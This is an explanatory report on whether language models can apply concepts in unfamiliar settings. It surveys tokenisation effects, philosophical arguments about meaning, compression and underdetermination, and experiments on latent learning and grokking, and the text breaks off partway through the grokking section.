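# Can language models apply concepts outside their usual context?

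## What it means to use a concept outside its usual setting

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it to predict the next word across a vast collection of books, web pages and code. Such programs can define photosynthesis, summarise a contract or explain a chess opening. They learned to do so from text in which people discuss these things in the usual ways, and researchers don't yet know how far the ability depends on that. A person who has the concept of a mirror image can apply it to a face, a word or a chess position they have never seen. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether a language model can do the same with the concepts it handles.

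Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, worked on concept extrapolation, the problem of extending a goal to situations that its original definition does not settle. In 2022, after someone challenged him to say what that would mean for a language model, he ran a small test on GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model. He took the line "The rain in Spain stays mainly in the", spelt each word backwards, and gave GPT-3 "ehT niar ni niapS syats ylniam ni eht". The right continuation is "nialp", the reverse of "plain". GPT-3 instead produced backwards words that, when reversed, begin "get could I Jages' rain in and or rain in the quages" and then become repetitive. It did supply "plain" when the line was spelt normally.

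Armstrong concluded that the model had picked up the backwards spelling but had stopped putting the words in a sensible order, and so had failed to extend its objective of producing coherent text to the new situation. Readers of his post objected that GPT-3 does not receive text as individual letters, that it had no time to work out the answer, and that a person in the same position might do no better. Judging these objections requires a rough understanding of how a language model works.

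### How language models work

A model receives text as tokens, which are chunks produced by a separate program called a tokeniser. A common word usually becomes one token and a rare string becomes several. The model therefore receives "plain" as a single numbered item that doesn't show it contains an "l", and receives its reverse, "nialp", as a few fragments with no visible connection to that item.

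The tokens go into a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier positions to each list. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs again. The stack has a fixed depth, so GPT-3 does about the same amount of calculation for a hard word as for an easy one.

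The weights are the numbers that govern all this. They start out random, as the computer scientist Stratos Idreos explains in Harvard's *Does AI understand?*, and training changes them. The first and longest stage, pretraining, imposes a penalty of −log *p* for each token, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. If that token was "plain" and the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1; if the model gave it 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty.

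Developers then usually fine-tune the model, continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers have used this method to produce reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. During in-context learning, the model uses information or examples in the prompt without any change to its weights, as when three sample sentences in an invented code enable it to decode a fourth.

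### Was the reversed sentence a fair test?

The complaint about tokens has gained considerable support since 2022. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of transformers of the same size on roughly the same amount of text. One model in each pair received ordinary tokens and the other received single bytes, which for English means single letters. On a test of manipulating the letters in words, the byte models scored above 99% at every size, and the token models scored between 70% and 81%. The byte models do more calculation per passage, because a passage has more letters than tokens, and they also had some extra training aids. But the smallest byte model beat a token model with fifteen times as many weights by 18 points, so extra calculation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

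*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) gave eight openly available models letter-level tasks on English words and on random strings of the same length. In most comparisons the two did not differ significantly, and in 23 of the 25 where they did, the random strings were easier. They should have been harder if unfamiliarity were the problem. The tokenisers put about 3.2 letters in each token for English words but only 1.9 for random strings, so more of the individual letters were visible to the models in the random strings.

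Still, a model can have information about a word's letters without being able to rearrange them. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) describes a small model whose token representations include spelling information. This made the model better at counting letters, but it still scored zero on reversing a word, the same as without the information. By contrast, *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 could restore sentences in which the letters of every word had been scrambled, reducing the edit distance from the original by 95%, even though scrambling also disrupts the tokens.

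Whether a setting is unusual for a model also depends on its training data. In *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models*, Yu, Xu and colleagues found that publicly available models could not make sense of reversed text, whereas models they trained from scratch on text in both directions handled the two equally well. Transformers can therefore learn to handle reversed text. But reversed text is no longer an unusual setting for a model trained on it, so the model's success is little help in answering Armstrong's question.

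The objection about time came from a reader who argued that most of us would type gibberish in GPT-3's place, with about a second to think before typing each token. Another reader replied that people can choose to think longer about a hard problem, and that if GPT-3's design rules this out, we should record that as a limitation rather than make the test easier. Reasoning models have since removed much of this constraint.

 

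In one task from *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026), the model gets a log of keystrokes, including backspaces, and has to give the resulting text. DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, got none right. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from the same base, got 94%, but used about a hundred times as many tokens as V3 on the keystroke tasks. GPT-4 scored zero and GPT-5 scored 100%. In their working, the reasoning models spell the tokens out letter by letter, which gets round the tokeniser. Longer working does not always help, though. Larni and colleagues found that one model, Qwen3.6-27B, was worse at recognising palindromes with its reasoning mode on (89%) than with it off (95%).

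The closest later match to Armstrong's test is an anecdote in the blog post *A chat with Claude* (2025). Its writer typed a question to Anthropic's model Claude entirely backwards, with no explanation. Claude reversed the text, kept the writer's small grammatical mistakes, and answered the question. This was a single exchange, and reading backwards text and replying normally is easier than continuing in backwards spelling. Even so, GPT-3's collapse is a poor guide to what later models can do.

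Later models still fail at some very literal tasks. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested leading models on copying strings of two symbols. Accuracy fell as the strings grew from about a hundred symbols to a few thousand, and repetitive strings were especially hard. The models lose track of their position in the string, so these errors are poor evidence that they lack the concept of copying. A test of whether a model can apply a concept in a new setting has to rule out such failures.

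### Comprehension and understanding

GPT-3 could finish the line about Spain in normal spelling and could produce backwards words, but it could not do both at once. Here, comprehension means handling a concept correctly in settings like those where it appears in training text, and understanding means being able to use it correctly in unfamiliar settings. Understanding is a matter of degree, since a model may use a concept correctly in one new setting but not in another.

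The literature has no fixed usage for "understanding" and "comprehension", and many writers treat them as synonyms. Hou and colleagues, for instance, use "sub-token understanding" and "character-level comprehension" to mean the same thing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives "comprehension" the deeper sense. In *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), he applies the phrase "competence without comprehension" to everything from bacteria upwards that does the right thing without grasping why. He describes comprehension as optional, late to arrive and partial even in humans. In an earlier passage, which Durusau quotes on a blog, Dennett describes how Alan Turing removed the "understanding" from arithmetic and calls what remained competence without comprehension, so he too uses the two words interchangeably. Dennett's "competence" is closer to what "comprehension" means here.

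The data scientist Keyon Vafa says in the Harvard article that "there's definitely no consensus" on what it would mean for a model to understand. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues try to make the disagreement more precise. They treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and ask that both be specific. Being specific about the system matters even for Armstrong's test. One reader showed GPT-3 reversing "alphabet" correctly using a recipe: space the letters out, number them, reverse the list, and join them up. The system that succeeded was GPT-3 together with a human's recipe, so the result is weak evidence about GPT-3 alone.

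Chen and colleagues then distinguish accounts that define understanding by what a system has inside it from accounts that define it by what the system can do. They imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of real measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. Someone who equates understanding with the test score will prefer LOOK-UP, while someone who looks at what is inside each program will prefer EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time. An ability-based account can also favour EQUATION if the test includes a time missing from the table, because LOOK-UP has no answer for it.

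Some philosophers add further requirements for understanding, such as conscious experience or the right causal contact with the thing understood. Chen and colleagues do not take sides on these requirements. The definition given above is based on abilities and leaves consciousness out. Under this definition, a model's internal workings still matter as evidence of whether an ability will extend beyond the cases tested.

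### Ways of moving a concept

A concept can leave its usual setting in several ways:

- The notation changes. Sweigart (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, wrote to chat models in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, and models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google read the message and replied.
- A rule changes, as when a model has to add in base 9 instead of base 10. Researchers call this a counterfactual task.
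- The subject matter changes. Vafa's example is a question about the order in which to stack a marble, a beach ball, a stove pot and some grass.
- A relation runs the other way. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that a small model, after fine-tuning on who each woman's husband was, could not name a single husband's wife.
- The purpose changes. A model that can explain what a conflict of interest is has to notice one while drafting a contract about something else.

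In the psychology of learning, transfer is the use of existing knowledge in a new situation. Transfer is near when the new situation resembles the one in which the knowledge was learned, and far when the two have little in common on the surface. For example, a pupil who has practised long division on three-digit numbers makes a near transfer when dividing four-digit numbers, while one who learned about feedback from a thermostat makes a far transfer when recognising it in a market. Doleh and Chinnam (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition (MAAC)*, take this distinction from a 2002 taxonomy by Barnett and Ceci. They cite other psychologists for the view that far transfer works mainly by analogy, which means matching the structure of two situations whose parts look different.

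A task that is close to a concept's usual setting for a person may be far from it for a model, and vice versa. Spelling a word backwards is easy for a child but was hard for GPT-3. The ROT13 cipher looks strange, but people have used it on the internet for decades, so a model may well have been trained on many examples.

For a model, distance from the usual setting means distance from its training distribution, which is the range of text it trains on, with each kind of text in its actual proportion. Suppose a model trains on sums of up to five digits. New five-digit sums test whether it has done more than memorise, but they come from the same distribution. Eight-digit sums lie outside it, so researchers call a test on them out-of-distribution. Chen and colleagues note that researchers often interpret failure on such a test as a failure of understanding.

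### Nobody outside the laboratories knows the training data

In a small experiment with sums, the researcher knows what the model trained on, but with a leading commercial model, nobody outside the company knows exactly. This is the main difficulty in the subject. Test questions and their answers can end up in the training text, a problem known as contamination. Doleh and Chinnam cite 2022 work by Magar and Schwartz showing that improvements in test scores often reflect memorised items. Chen and colleagues ask how an evaluator can tell true generalisation from a close fit to the training data when those data are enormous and private.

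Armstrong's test has the same weakness. He granted that GPT-3's training data must have included some backwards words, though not many. His post, which has been online since 2022, also gives the right answer, so a newer model that continues the line with "nialp" may have learned it there. Using a new sentence would avoid that problem, but we still wouldn't know how much other backwards text was in the model's training data, or whether its developers had trained it on puzzles of this kind.

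Researchers have therefore looked for ways to control what is new to a model. Some train small models from scratch on data they made themselves, and some teach invented facts to an existing model. Others change a rule so that the memorised answer becomes wrong, or train a model only on text from before a certain date and ask it about what came later. But a model that a university group can train from scratch is far smaller than the ones people use, and a task with a changed rule may be harder for reasons unrelated to its novelty.

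## Theoretical arguments about what training on text can produce

Language models learn by predicting the next token in human text. Some researchers argue that a model trained this way must acquire general concepts, and others argue that it can't. None of these arguments is conclusive, but each points to a particular kind of success or failure to look for.

### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a language model cannot learn what words mean. They call anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, its form. Meaning, for them, is the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and understanding a sentence is recovering that intent. Their argument has three premises:

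1. A language model trains only on predicting strings, so it receives only form.
2. Meaning connects form to something outside language.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information to learn that connection.

They conclude that a language model cannot learn meaning, and that more text won't help.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story about two English speakers on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one islander's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. It handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can still pass as her friend by replying "Cool idea, great job!", a phrase it has often seen used. But when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from a few sticks, the octopus can't give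 her a useful answer. Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

Current chatbots give sensible advice when asked how to fend off a bear. But they trained on a web with plenty of advice about bears, whereas the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment saw only two people's chat, so the chatbots' success is weak evidence against the argument. When colleagues suggested that the octopus might succeed with enough text, Bender and Koller replied that people constantly have new things to say, so it would need to memorise infinitely many responses. This reply is the part of the argument relevant to unfamiliar settings, and it assumes that a system trained on form alone can only memorise.

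Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, disputes the assumption that a model trained on word patterns has only word patterns. The training task determines which outputs score well, but not how the network produces them. The conclusion doesn't follow without the further premise that syntax is never enough for semantics, which Søgaard points out is an empirical claim.

An example from Bender and Koller supports the reply. They imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub and then asked what a program will output. They call this test patently unfair because the code does not come with its inputs and outputs. They concede that GitHub also holds unit tests, which are short pieces of code that state what a function should return for a given input. In their view, a model could use these only if its developer had equipped it to recognise them. But next-token training already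 penalises a model for predicting the wrong value in a unit test. Ordinary text also records many outcomes, such as error messages and cooking failures.

Bender and Koller limit their claim to systems trained purely on string prediction. Developers now fine-tune commercial models on people's ratings and use reinforcement learning on code that is executed, so the models most people use no longer meet that condition.

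#### Positions in the debate

Søgaard sorts the wider debate by two kinds of semantics. Inferential semantics concerns how expressions relate to each other, such as the fact that buying a car implies buying a vehicle. Referential semantics concerns how words relate to things in the world. Søgaard finds five positions in the literature:

| Position | Inferential semantics | Referential semantics |
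|---|---|---|
| All syntax (Bender and Koller) | No | No |
| Inference only | Yes | No |
| Reference from inside | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal structure resembles the structure of the world |
| Reference from outside | Yes | Yes, because the model belongs to a chain of speakers, as a name refers through the people who pass it on |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only after learning from human feedback |

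Søgaard rejects the view that only chatbots, meaning models fine-tuned for dialogue, understand language. In his thought experiment, a model is already so good at dialogue that fine-tuning changes none of its weights. The model would then be identical before and after fine-tuning, but on this view it would understand language only afterward. Søgaard prefers the view that reference has both internal and external sources.

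The main evidence for an internal source is that researchers have matched word representations from different languages without a dictionary and extracted translations. This works only if the representations are arranged similarly in each language. Bender and Koller had anticipated something like this, writing that if translation systems trained without paired texts became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They added that one could instead decide that accurate translation doesn't require understanding, but if someone always responds that way, no such result can count against their view.

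The source of a word's reference matters less to understanding, as this report uses the term, than one might expect from the debate. Søgaard notes that on a purely external account of reference, even a model that has learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would count as understanding language. A model's ability to apply a concept in a new setting depends more on whether it has memorised its training text or learned something general from it.

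### Compression

Limited capacity is one reason to expect language models to learn general rules. Most models can memorise only a small fraction of their vast and varied training text, and a rule that covers many cases takes up less capacity than the cases themselves. Since training rewards accurate prediction, it should favour networks that have learned such rules. Søgaard gives the example of the line "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou", where the missing word is "viewest". Someone who has memorised Shakespeare's sonnet can recall the word, but anyone else has to guess it from what they know about mirrors, faces and old verbs.

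A rule can take much less space to store than a list of the answers it gives. A table of all sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries, while the method of adding column by column and carrying takes a few lines and also works for longer numbers.

Learning theory has a standard theorem about this, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, use as their starting point. Suppose a learner finds a rule that fits all *n* of its training examples, and that describing the rule takes *L* bits. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's error rate on new examples is at most

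(*L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *n*.

With 100,000 examples, a rule of 1,000 bits and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.7%. A table that stores 100,000 yes-or-no answers needs at least 100,000 bits, which raises the limit to 69%, too high to give any assurance. The limit is lower for short rules because there are few of them, so a bad one is unlikely to fit 100,000 examples by luck.

This is a good reply to the claim that a model can only memorise, but a much weaker reason to expect understanding, because the theorem assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. A short rule might also hold outside that distribution, as column addition does, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Compression can even favour a list over a rule when there are few cases to store. Yang and colleagues describe a learner that must recognise strings made of some 0s followed by the same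 number of 1s. If it trains on all strings of up to four symbols, only "01" and "0011" qualify. Those two strings can take less space to store than a procedure for counting and comparing, and a learner that stores only the strings will wrongly reject "000111".

### Many rules fit the same data

Many functions can fit the same training data perfectly and still differ on other inputs. Suppose a model learns to add whole numbers from 0 to 99, but trains only on the 5,050 ordered pairs, out of 10,000, whose sum is below 100. Ordinary addition fits all of them, and so does a function that adds the numbers and keeps only the last two digits. Both give 85 for 47 + 38, but for 70 + 50 ordinary addition gives 120 and the other function gives 20. The two differ on all 4,950 remaining pairs. A function could also follow ordinary addition on some of those pairs and the two-digit version on the rest,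 so at least 2^4,950 functions fit the training data perfectly.

The training data leave open which function a learner will end up with, which philosophers call underdetermination. A good score on more data of the same kind therefore cannot show which function it has learned. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, apply this point to language models, which they describe as inherently non-identifiable. They argue that some of the qualities people value in these models do not follow from good statistical generalisation and need a separate explanation. In Søgaard's example, two models both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but one has linked "door" to slamming and the other has linked it to Benny. Their predictions will differ when someone else slams something.

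When several functions fit the training data equally well, something other than the data must determine which one the model learns. In practice, training tends to settle on a simpler one, a tendency called simplicity bias. This often helps, since ordinary addition is simpler than addition with a patchwork of exceptions. But which function is simpler depends on the machine. For a calculator with a two-digit display, keeping only the last two digits of a sum is simpler than ordinary addition because the display has no room for a third digit.

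#### When the simpler rule is a shortcut

A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the training data for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. Yang and colleagues showed that simplicity bias can lead a network to learn a shortcut even when it could have represented the true rule.

Yang and colleagues trained pairs of small transformers to evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit at each step. In add(square(double(2)), 1), for example, the model doubles 2 to get 4, squares it to get 16 and keeps the 6, then adds 1 to get 7. One model in each pair received all the written working so far, as an ordinary reasoning model does. The other, a recursive model, received each subproblem in a fresh context, solved it there, and passed back only the answer. They proved that a transformer given the full working can imitate the recursive one with few extra resources, so it has the capacity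 for the right rule.

Both models were almost perfect when the working was no longer than the 595-token limit used in training. When it was between 1.25 and 1.5 times that limit, the full-view model got 24.5% right and the recursive model got 99.3%. Beyond 1.5 times, the full-view model scored between 6% and 14%, roughly the same as guessing a digit.

In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues built training problems in which a value computed deep inside the expression always equaled the final answer. The full-view model scored 100% on new problems of this kind. When the two values no longer matched, its score fell to 7%, and 93% of its answers were the inner value it had learned to copy. The recursive model, which had no access to that value, still scored 87%. Five other planted coincidences, including one in which the answer's position in the text identified it, gave similar results.

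They also proved a theorem that comes close to the distinction between comprehension and understanding. If the full-view learner has found a rule shorter than any rule that uses only the subproblem, it must answer at least one subproblem correctly inside its training text but incorrectly when that subproblem appears alone.

The planted coincidences held in every training example, but real text is messier, so this evidence does not prove that language models learn shortcuts everywhere. Each passage in which a cue misleads makes the cue a worse rule, just as adding "70 + 50 = 120" to the training sums would rule out the two-digit function. The variety that the compression argument relies on therefore also removes shortcuts, at least where that variety exists. The researchers also helped the recursive model by choosing what to hide from it, and its guarantee covers familiar subproblems in new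 surroundings but not new kinds of subproblem.

### Knowledge in pieces

A model could have the right rule in every small area and still fail to connect those areas. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth raised this possibility in a November 2025 post, *Insofar As I Think LLMs “Don’t Really Understand Things”*. He asks readers to imagine photographing small parts of a world map, putting the photographs in a bag and forgetting the map. A person who found the bag would try to assemble the pieces, but Wentworth suggests that a language model just has them as separate pieces. It may chain three or four together to answer a question, but it would never get the idea of continental drift from the whole map, or detect that the pieces could not all fit.

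Wentworth based this argument on seeing models define a symbol in a mathematical proof and later use it as though it meant something incompatible. He infers that the models were not writing from a single, existing picture of the proof. If he is right, a model can have every fact a new situation requires and still fail, because those facts never appeared together. Researchers have formally described a related problem under the name latent learning, which means learning information that is irrelevant to the present task but usable in a later one.

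Wentworth presents this as what he thinks when he is being sceptical, and commenters gave him reasons to doubt it. Several said that people are inconsistent too. One recalled a video game player who advised building something "as soon as possible" and then posted a build order with that item near the bottom. Another pointed out that millions of people looked at accurate maps without thinking of continental drift (though someone else remembered noticing the fit of the continents as a child). A third observed that users constantly restart and rewind models, which exposes flaws that would not show up in a single conversation with a person.

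These replies show that humans fall short of the standard that the map story implies, but there may still be a real difference between humans and models. A person who notices a contradiction can usually fix it and remember the fix, and one commenter thought that models lack this kind of continual learning. Wentworth similarly says, though without confidence, that people do not need a brain three times larger to notice an inconsistency.

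He also raises the most serious objection himself, which is that larger models assemble larger consistent pieces. If that continues, the limit he describes will keep moving. He calls this a "pretty decent argument" but complains about the rate of progress. The evidence from proofs has already changed. By 2025, AI systems had produced verified solutions to open research questions, as Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind notes in the paper discussed below. A proof checker rejects a proof that uses a symbol in two incompatible ways, so these systems can keep at least that kind of argument consistent, although the checker may be partly responsible.

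### New premises

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) accepts that language models can find patterns and prove theorems, but argues that they still can't invent a theory. The paper uses three terms from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, which are easiest to explain with an example. The example has the rule "fires make smoke", the case "there is a fire in the shed" and the result "there is smoke above the shed".

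- Deduction goes from the rule and the case to the result. If the premises are true, so is the conclusion.
- Induction goes from many cases and results to the rule. After enough fires with smoke, you expect smoke from the next one.
- Abduction goes from the rule and the result to the case. You see smoke and suppose there is a fire, though it might be steam.

Zahavy extends abduction to include inventing a new rule to explain something surprising, and his test case is Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity. He argues that induction could not have produced the theory because there was almost no error to learn from. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's resistance to acceleration matches its response to gravity, as Newton's theory requires. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an unseen planet. Zahavy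 argues that deduction could not have produced the theory either, because deduction starts from premises and Einstein needed new ones. Einstein found one by imagining that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. Zahavy concludes that a language model is "structurally incapable" of inventing such a premise because it has no physical experience to draw on.

Part of Zahavy's argument holds. A system that only compresses its data would have had little reason to replace Newton's theory, and might well have added a planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit. But this argument concerns what a training penalty rewards, and a trained model can do things that no penalty directly rewarded. Zahavy himself thinks an AI system could plausibly have noticed that Newton's absolute time conflicts with the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations, so the literature did contain some sign of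 a problem with Newton's theory.

In an ARC puzzle, a solver sees between two and five pairs of coloured grids and must find the hidden rule. Zahavy concedes that this is too little data for induction and that solving a puzzle takes an abductive leap. A model that solves ARC puzzles can therefore perform abduction in his sense. His narrower claim is that inventing physical theories requires a special kind of abduction, based on simulated physical experience, and he limits his proposal to the physical sciences.

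*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) argues that physical experience is not necessary even there, using Max Planck as a counterexample. In 1900, Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation in discrete units. Balani and Panda say that classical physics predicted that a hot body would radiate infinite energy, and that Planck changed an assumption to avoid this result. Historians doubt that this problem motivated him, but the counterexample works either way, because he was working with equations and not from bodily intuition.

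Balani and Panda report two other replies to Zahavy. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route, starting from quantum field theory. This objection is weaker than it sounds, since Einstein did not have quantum field theory and somebody had to invent its premises. Michael Farmer gives a stronger reply based on "identity abduction", which means recognising that two separately developed structures are the same. Einstein's insight about gravity and acceleration may be an example, and nothing obvious prevents a system trained on text from making that kind of connection.

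Balani and Panda nevertheless agree with Zahavy that current models lack something. They think a system can abandon a rule only if it suffers a physical penalty for being wrong. They also prove that the spread of a fixed model's output probabilities depends on its weights, settings and prompt, and not on whether the answer is true. This result is correct, but it holds for any fixed procedure, including one that reasons well. They do not test whether a physical penalty would improve abduction.

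The measurements they cite are more useful. In one study, a Llama model with 70 billion weights was right every time when recalling established results, but only 17% of the time on problems its training data was unlikely to have covered. The spread of its output probabilities was almost the same in both cases, so it didn't indicate which problems were unfamiliar. In another study, by Sun and Saparov, models proposed good explanations in simple invented worlds and much worse ones as the worlds grew more complex. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) tests whether models can infer the hidden hypothesis behind observed behaviour, and its title indicates that they cannot. These are real weaknesses, but a success rate that declines with difficulty looks more like a limited ability than the structural absence of one.

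### What experiments could check

Bender and Koller's Java example is the most testable part of their argument because it implies a specific failure. If they are right, a model trained on code alone, with every recorded input and output removed, should be unable to predict a new program's output. Success would count heavily against their argument. For natural language, Søgaard looks inside the network for an arrangement of concepts that matches an independent one, such as the arrangement in a model trained on images.

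According to the compression argument, as training examples become too numerous and varied for a network of fixed size to store, the network should shift from memorizing cases towards learning a rule, and its accuracy on new examples of the same kind should rise. Underdetermination implies that this improvement may not extend to other kinds of examples. Networks with equal training scores could behave quite differently on numbers, lengths or contexts that the training data never covered. A few training examples in which a misleading cue points to the wrong answer should also affect what the network learns more than many in which it points to the right one. Testing either idea requires control over everything the network trains on.

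A natural test of Wentworth's idea is to teach a model several facts separately, check that it can recall each one, and then ask a question that requires all of them. If he is right, accuracy should fall as the number of facts rises, and larger models should be able to combine more facts. One of his commenters proposed a neater test, in which the sentences of two proofs that use the same variable names are mixed together and a model has to reconstruct both.

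Testing Zahavy's claim would require a model with only the knowledge Einstein had before he discovered relativity. If the claim is right, the model should be able to derive the consequences of the new principle when given it, but should never propose the principle itself. Some researchers have tried to get a model to rediscover relativity by training it only on text written before the discovery.

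## Experiments on transformers trained from scratch

A researcher who trains a transformer from scratch makes all of its training data, and so knows which facts, symbols and combinations are new to it. The researcher can also check whether the transformer has each piece of knowledge an answer requires. If it has every piece and still gets the answer wrong, the problem lies in applying what it has learned. We can learn very little from a wrong answer if the training data left out one of the pieces.

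### Latent learning

Blodgett and Tolman studied rats in mazes that contained food and water. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored both, but when they later returned to the maze hungry or thirsty, they rushed to the food or water. Psychologists call this latent learning. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that neural networks mostly fail to do this.

They consider a network trained on sequences of the form [*x*, *t*, *f*(*x*, *t*)], where *x* is an input such as a document, *t* is a task such as a question about it, and *f*(*x*, *t*) is the right answer. Let *t*′ be a different question about the same document, of a kind that the network has learned to answer elsewhere. They claim that training on *x* with *t* will not in general enable the network to give *f*(*x*, *t*′) without *x* in the prompt, even if it could have answered *t*′ with *x* in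 the prompt, and even if it would have predicted *t*′ as a likely question.

Suppose that *x* is "Plato taught Aristotle", *t* is "Who did Plato teach?" and *t*′ is "Who taught Aristotle?", and let *x*′ be an empty prompt. After training on *x* with *t*, there are four things to test:

| Prompt | In symbols | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Plato taught Aristotle. Who did Plato teach? | *x*, *t* | Right |
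| Who did Plato teach? | *x*′, *t* | Right |
| Plato taught Aristotle. Who taught Aristotle? | *x*, *t*′ | Right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | *x*′, *t*′ | Wrong |

A right answer to "Who did Plato teach?" with no context shows that the weights hold the fact. A right answer to "Who taught Aristotle?" with the sentence in view shows that the network can turn the relation round. The prediction is that it can't do both at once. (In large models, researchers call this the reversal curse.)

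Lampinen and colleagues invented 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an opposite, which gave 20,000 facts. They trained 12-layer transformers of roughly 100 million weights on all of these facts and on the reverse of 19,800 of them. The networks could recall the other 200 facts in the forward direction and could reverse a relation given in the prompt, but they scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals. This is surprising if training favours compact rules, because a network that could derive one direction from the other would need to store about half as many facts, and the data contained 19,800 examples of such reversals.

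The codebook experiment shows the same thing with a skill instead of a fact. Each of 4,096 invented codebooks replaces 40 input symbols with symbols from a set of 128. Some training documents list a codebook's definition, some show a message and its encoding, and some do both. For certain codebooks, the researchers left some symbols out of every training message but kept them in the definitions. They then asked the networks to encode messages made only of those symbols. The networks could recite the definition, and could encode the messages when the definition was in the prompt, but without it they again scored close to zero.

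The third test was closer to the rat experiments. An agent moved through mazes of small rooms, each maze containing 20 objects. Only 15 of them were destinations in training, but the agent passed the other five many times. One version used reinforcement learning from images in 3,072 mazes, and another trained a network to predict the moves in recorded optimal routes through 100 mazes. Both agents were much worse at reaching the five objects than the 15, although they could find some by wandering. Training also required the agents to reconstruct or predict what they saw, so they had not simply ignored the five.

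#### Oracle retrieval

Lampinen and colleagues then gave the networks a substitute for episodic memory, which lets a person recall a particular event. Before each question, a program put an earlier training document containing the needed information into the prompt, usually with some irrelevant ones. They call this oracle retrieval because the program always finds a relevant document. With it, the networks did very well on the missing reversals and the codebook test. The maze agents also improved, but still did far worse on the five objects than on the trained destinations.

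Neither retrieving irrelevant documents nor training on larger batches helped with the reversals, so the benefit came from the content of the retrieved document.

Retrieval also required training examples that gave the network practice at using its prompt. In the reversal data, one sequence in eight contained both a fact and its reverse, so the network could practise in-context learning by predicting the second from the first. When the researchers removed these sequences, the network with retrieval scored only about 12% on reversals missing from the training data. In the equivalent codebook experiment, it scored about 6%. Both networks had still trained with retrieved documents in their prompts. A plausible reason for the low scores is that the networks could already answer most training questions from their weights, so training did little to make them use the documents.

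In a further benchmark, with more natural sentences about 1,100 entities, a network can appear to have learned latent information when it is only guessing from associations. For example, if the training text says that other birds have wings, a network can guess that eagles do without combining any facts. Even the networks without retrieval did fairly well on reversals when such associations were available, but accuracy fell with and without retrieval when the researchers weakened the associations.

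With the oracle, the model also doesn't have to find the right memory, which is the hard part of remembering. In the recorded-route mazes, the researchers had to pick routes that started at or near the agent's position. The experiments therefore show that the failure lies in how training stores information, but they don't show that a practical retrieval system would fix it.

### Longer training and grokking

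Such networks may need to train for longer. A network that has memorised its training answers sometimes learns the general rule much later, often suddenly, while its training accuracy hardly changes. Researchers call this grokking, and first reported it in small networks learning tasks such as modular arithmetic. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, looked for grokking in networks that had to combine facts.

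In their composition task, a network that has learned "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" has to complete "Barack's wife was born in" immediately, without writing out intermediate steps. The researchers generated 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each and trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts. They also trained it on many two-step combinations, but drew these from only 95% of the facts. They could then test it on new combinations of facts from that 95%, and on combinations of facts from the remaining 5%, which had appeared in training only individually.

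After about 14,000 training steps, the network got over 99% of its training examples right, but its accuracy on new combinations from the 95% had never exceeded 9.2%. The researchers kept training, and after roughly 50 times as many steps, accuracy on these combinations was almost perfect. Accuracy on the other 5% stayed at zero, even after two million steps.

#### Why the rule appears late

Storage plausibly explains the late change. A network that memorised everything had to store the 40,000 facts and the roughly 274,000 two-step combinations in the training data, or about 314,000 items. A network that looked up one fact and then another needed at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Training included weight decay, which steadily pushes weights to be smaller and so favours the solution that stores less in the long run. Memorising comes first because it is quicker to learn.

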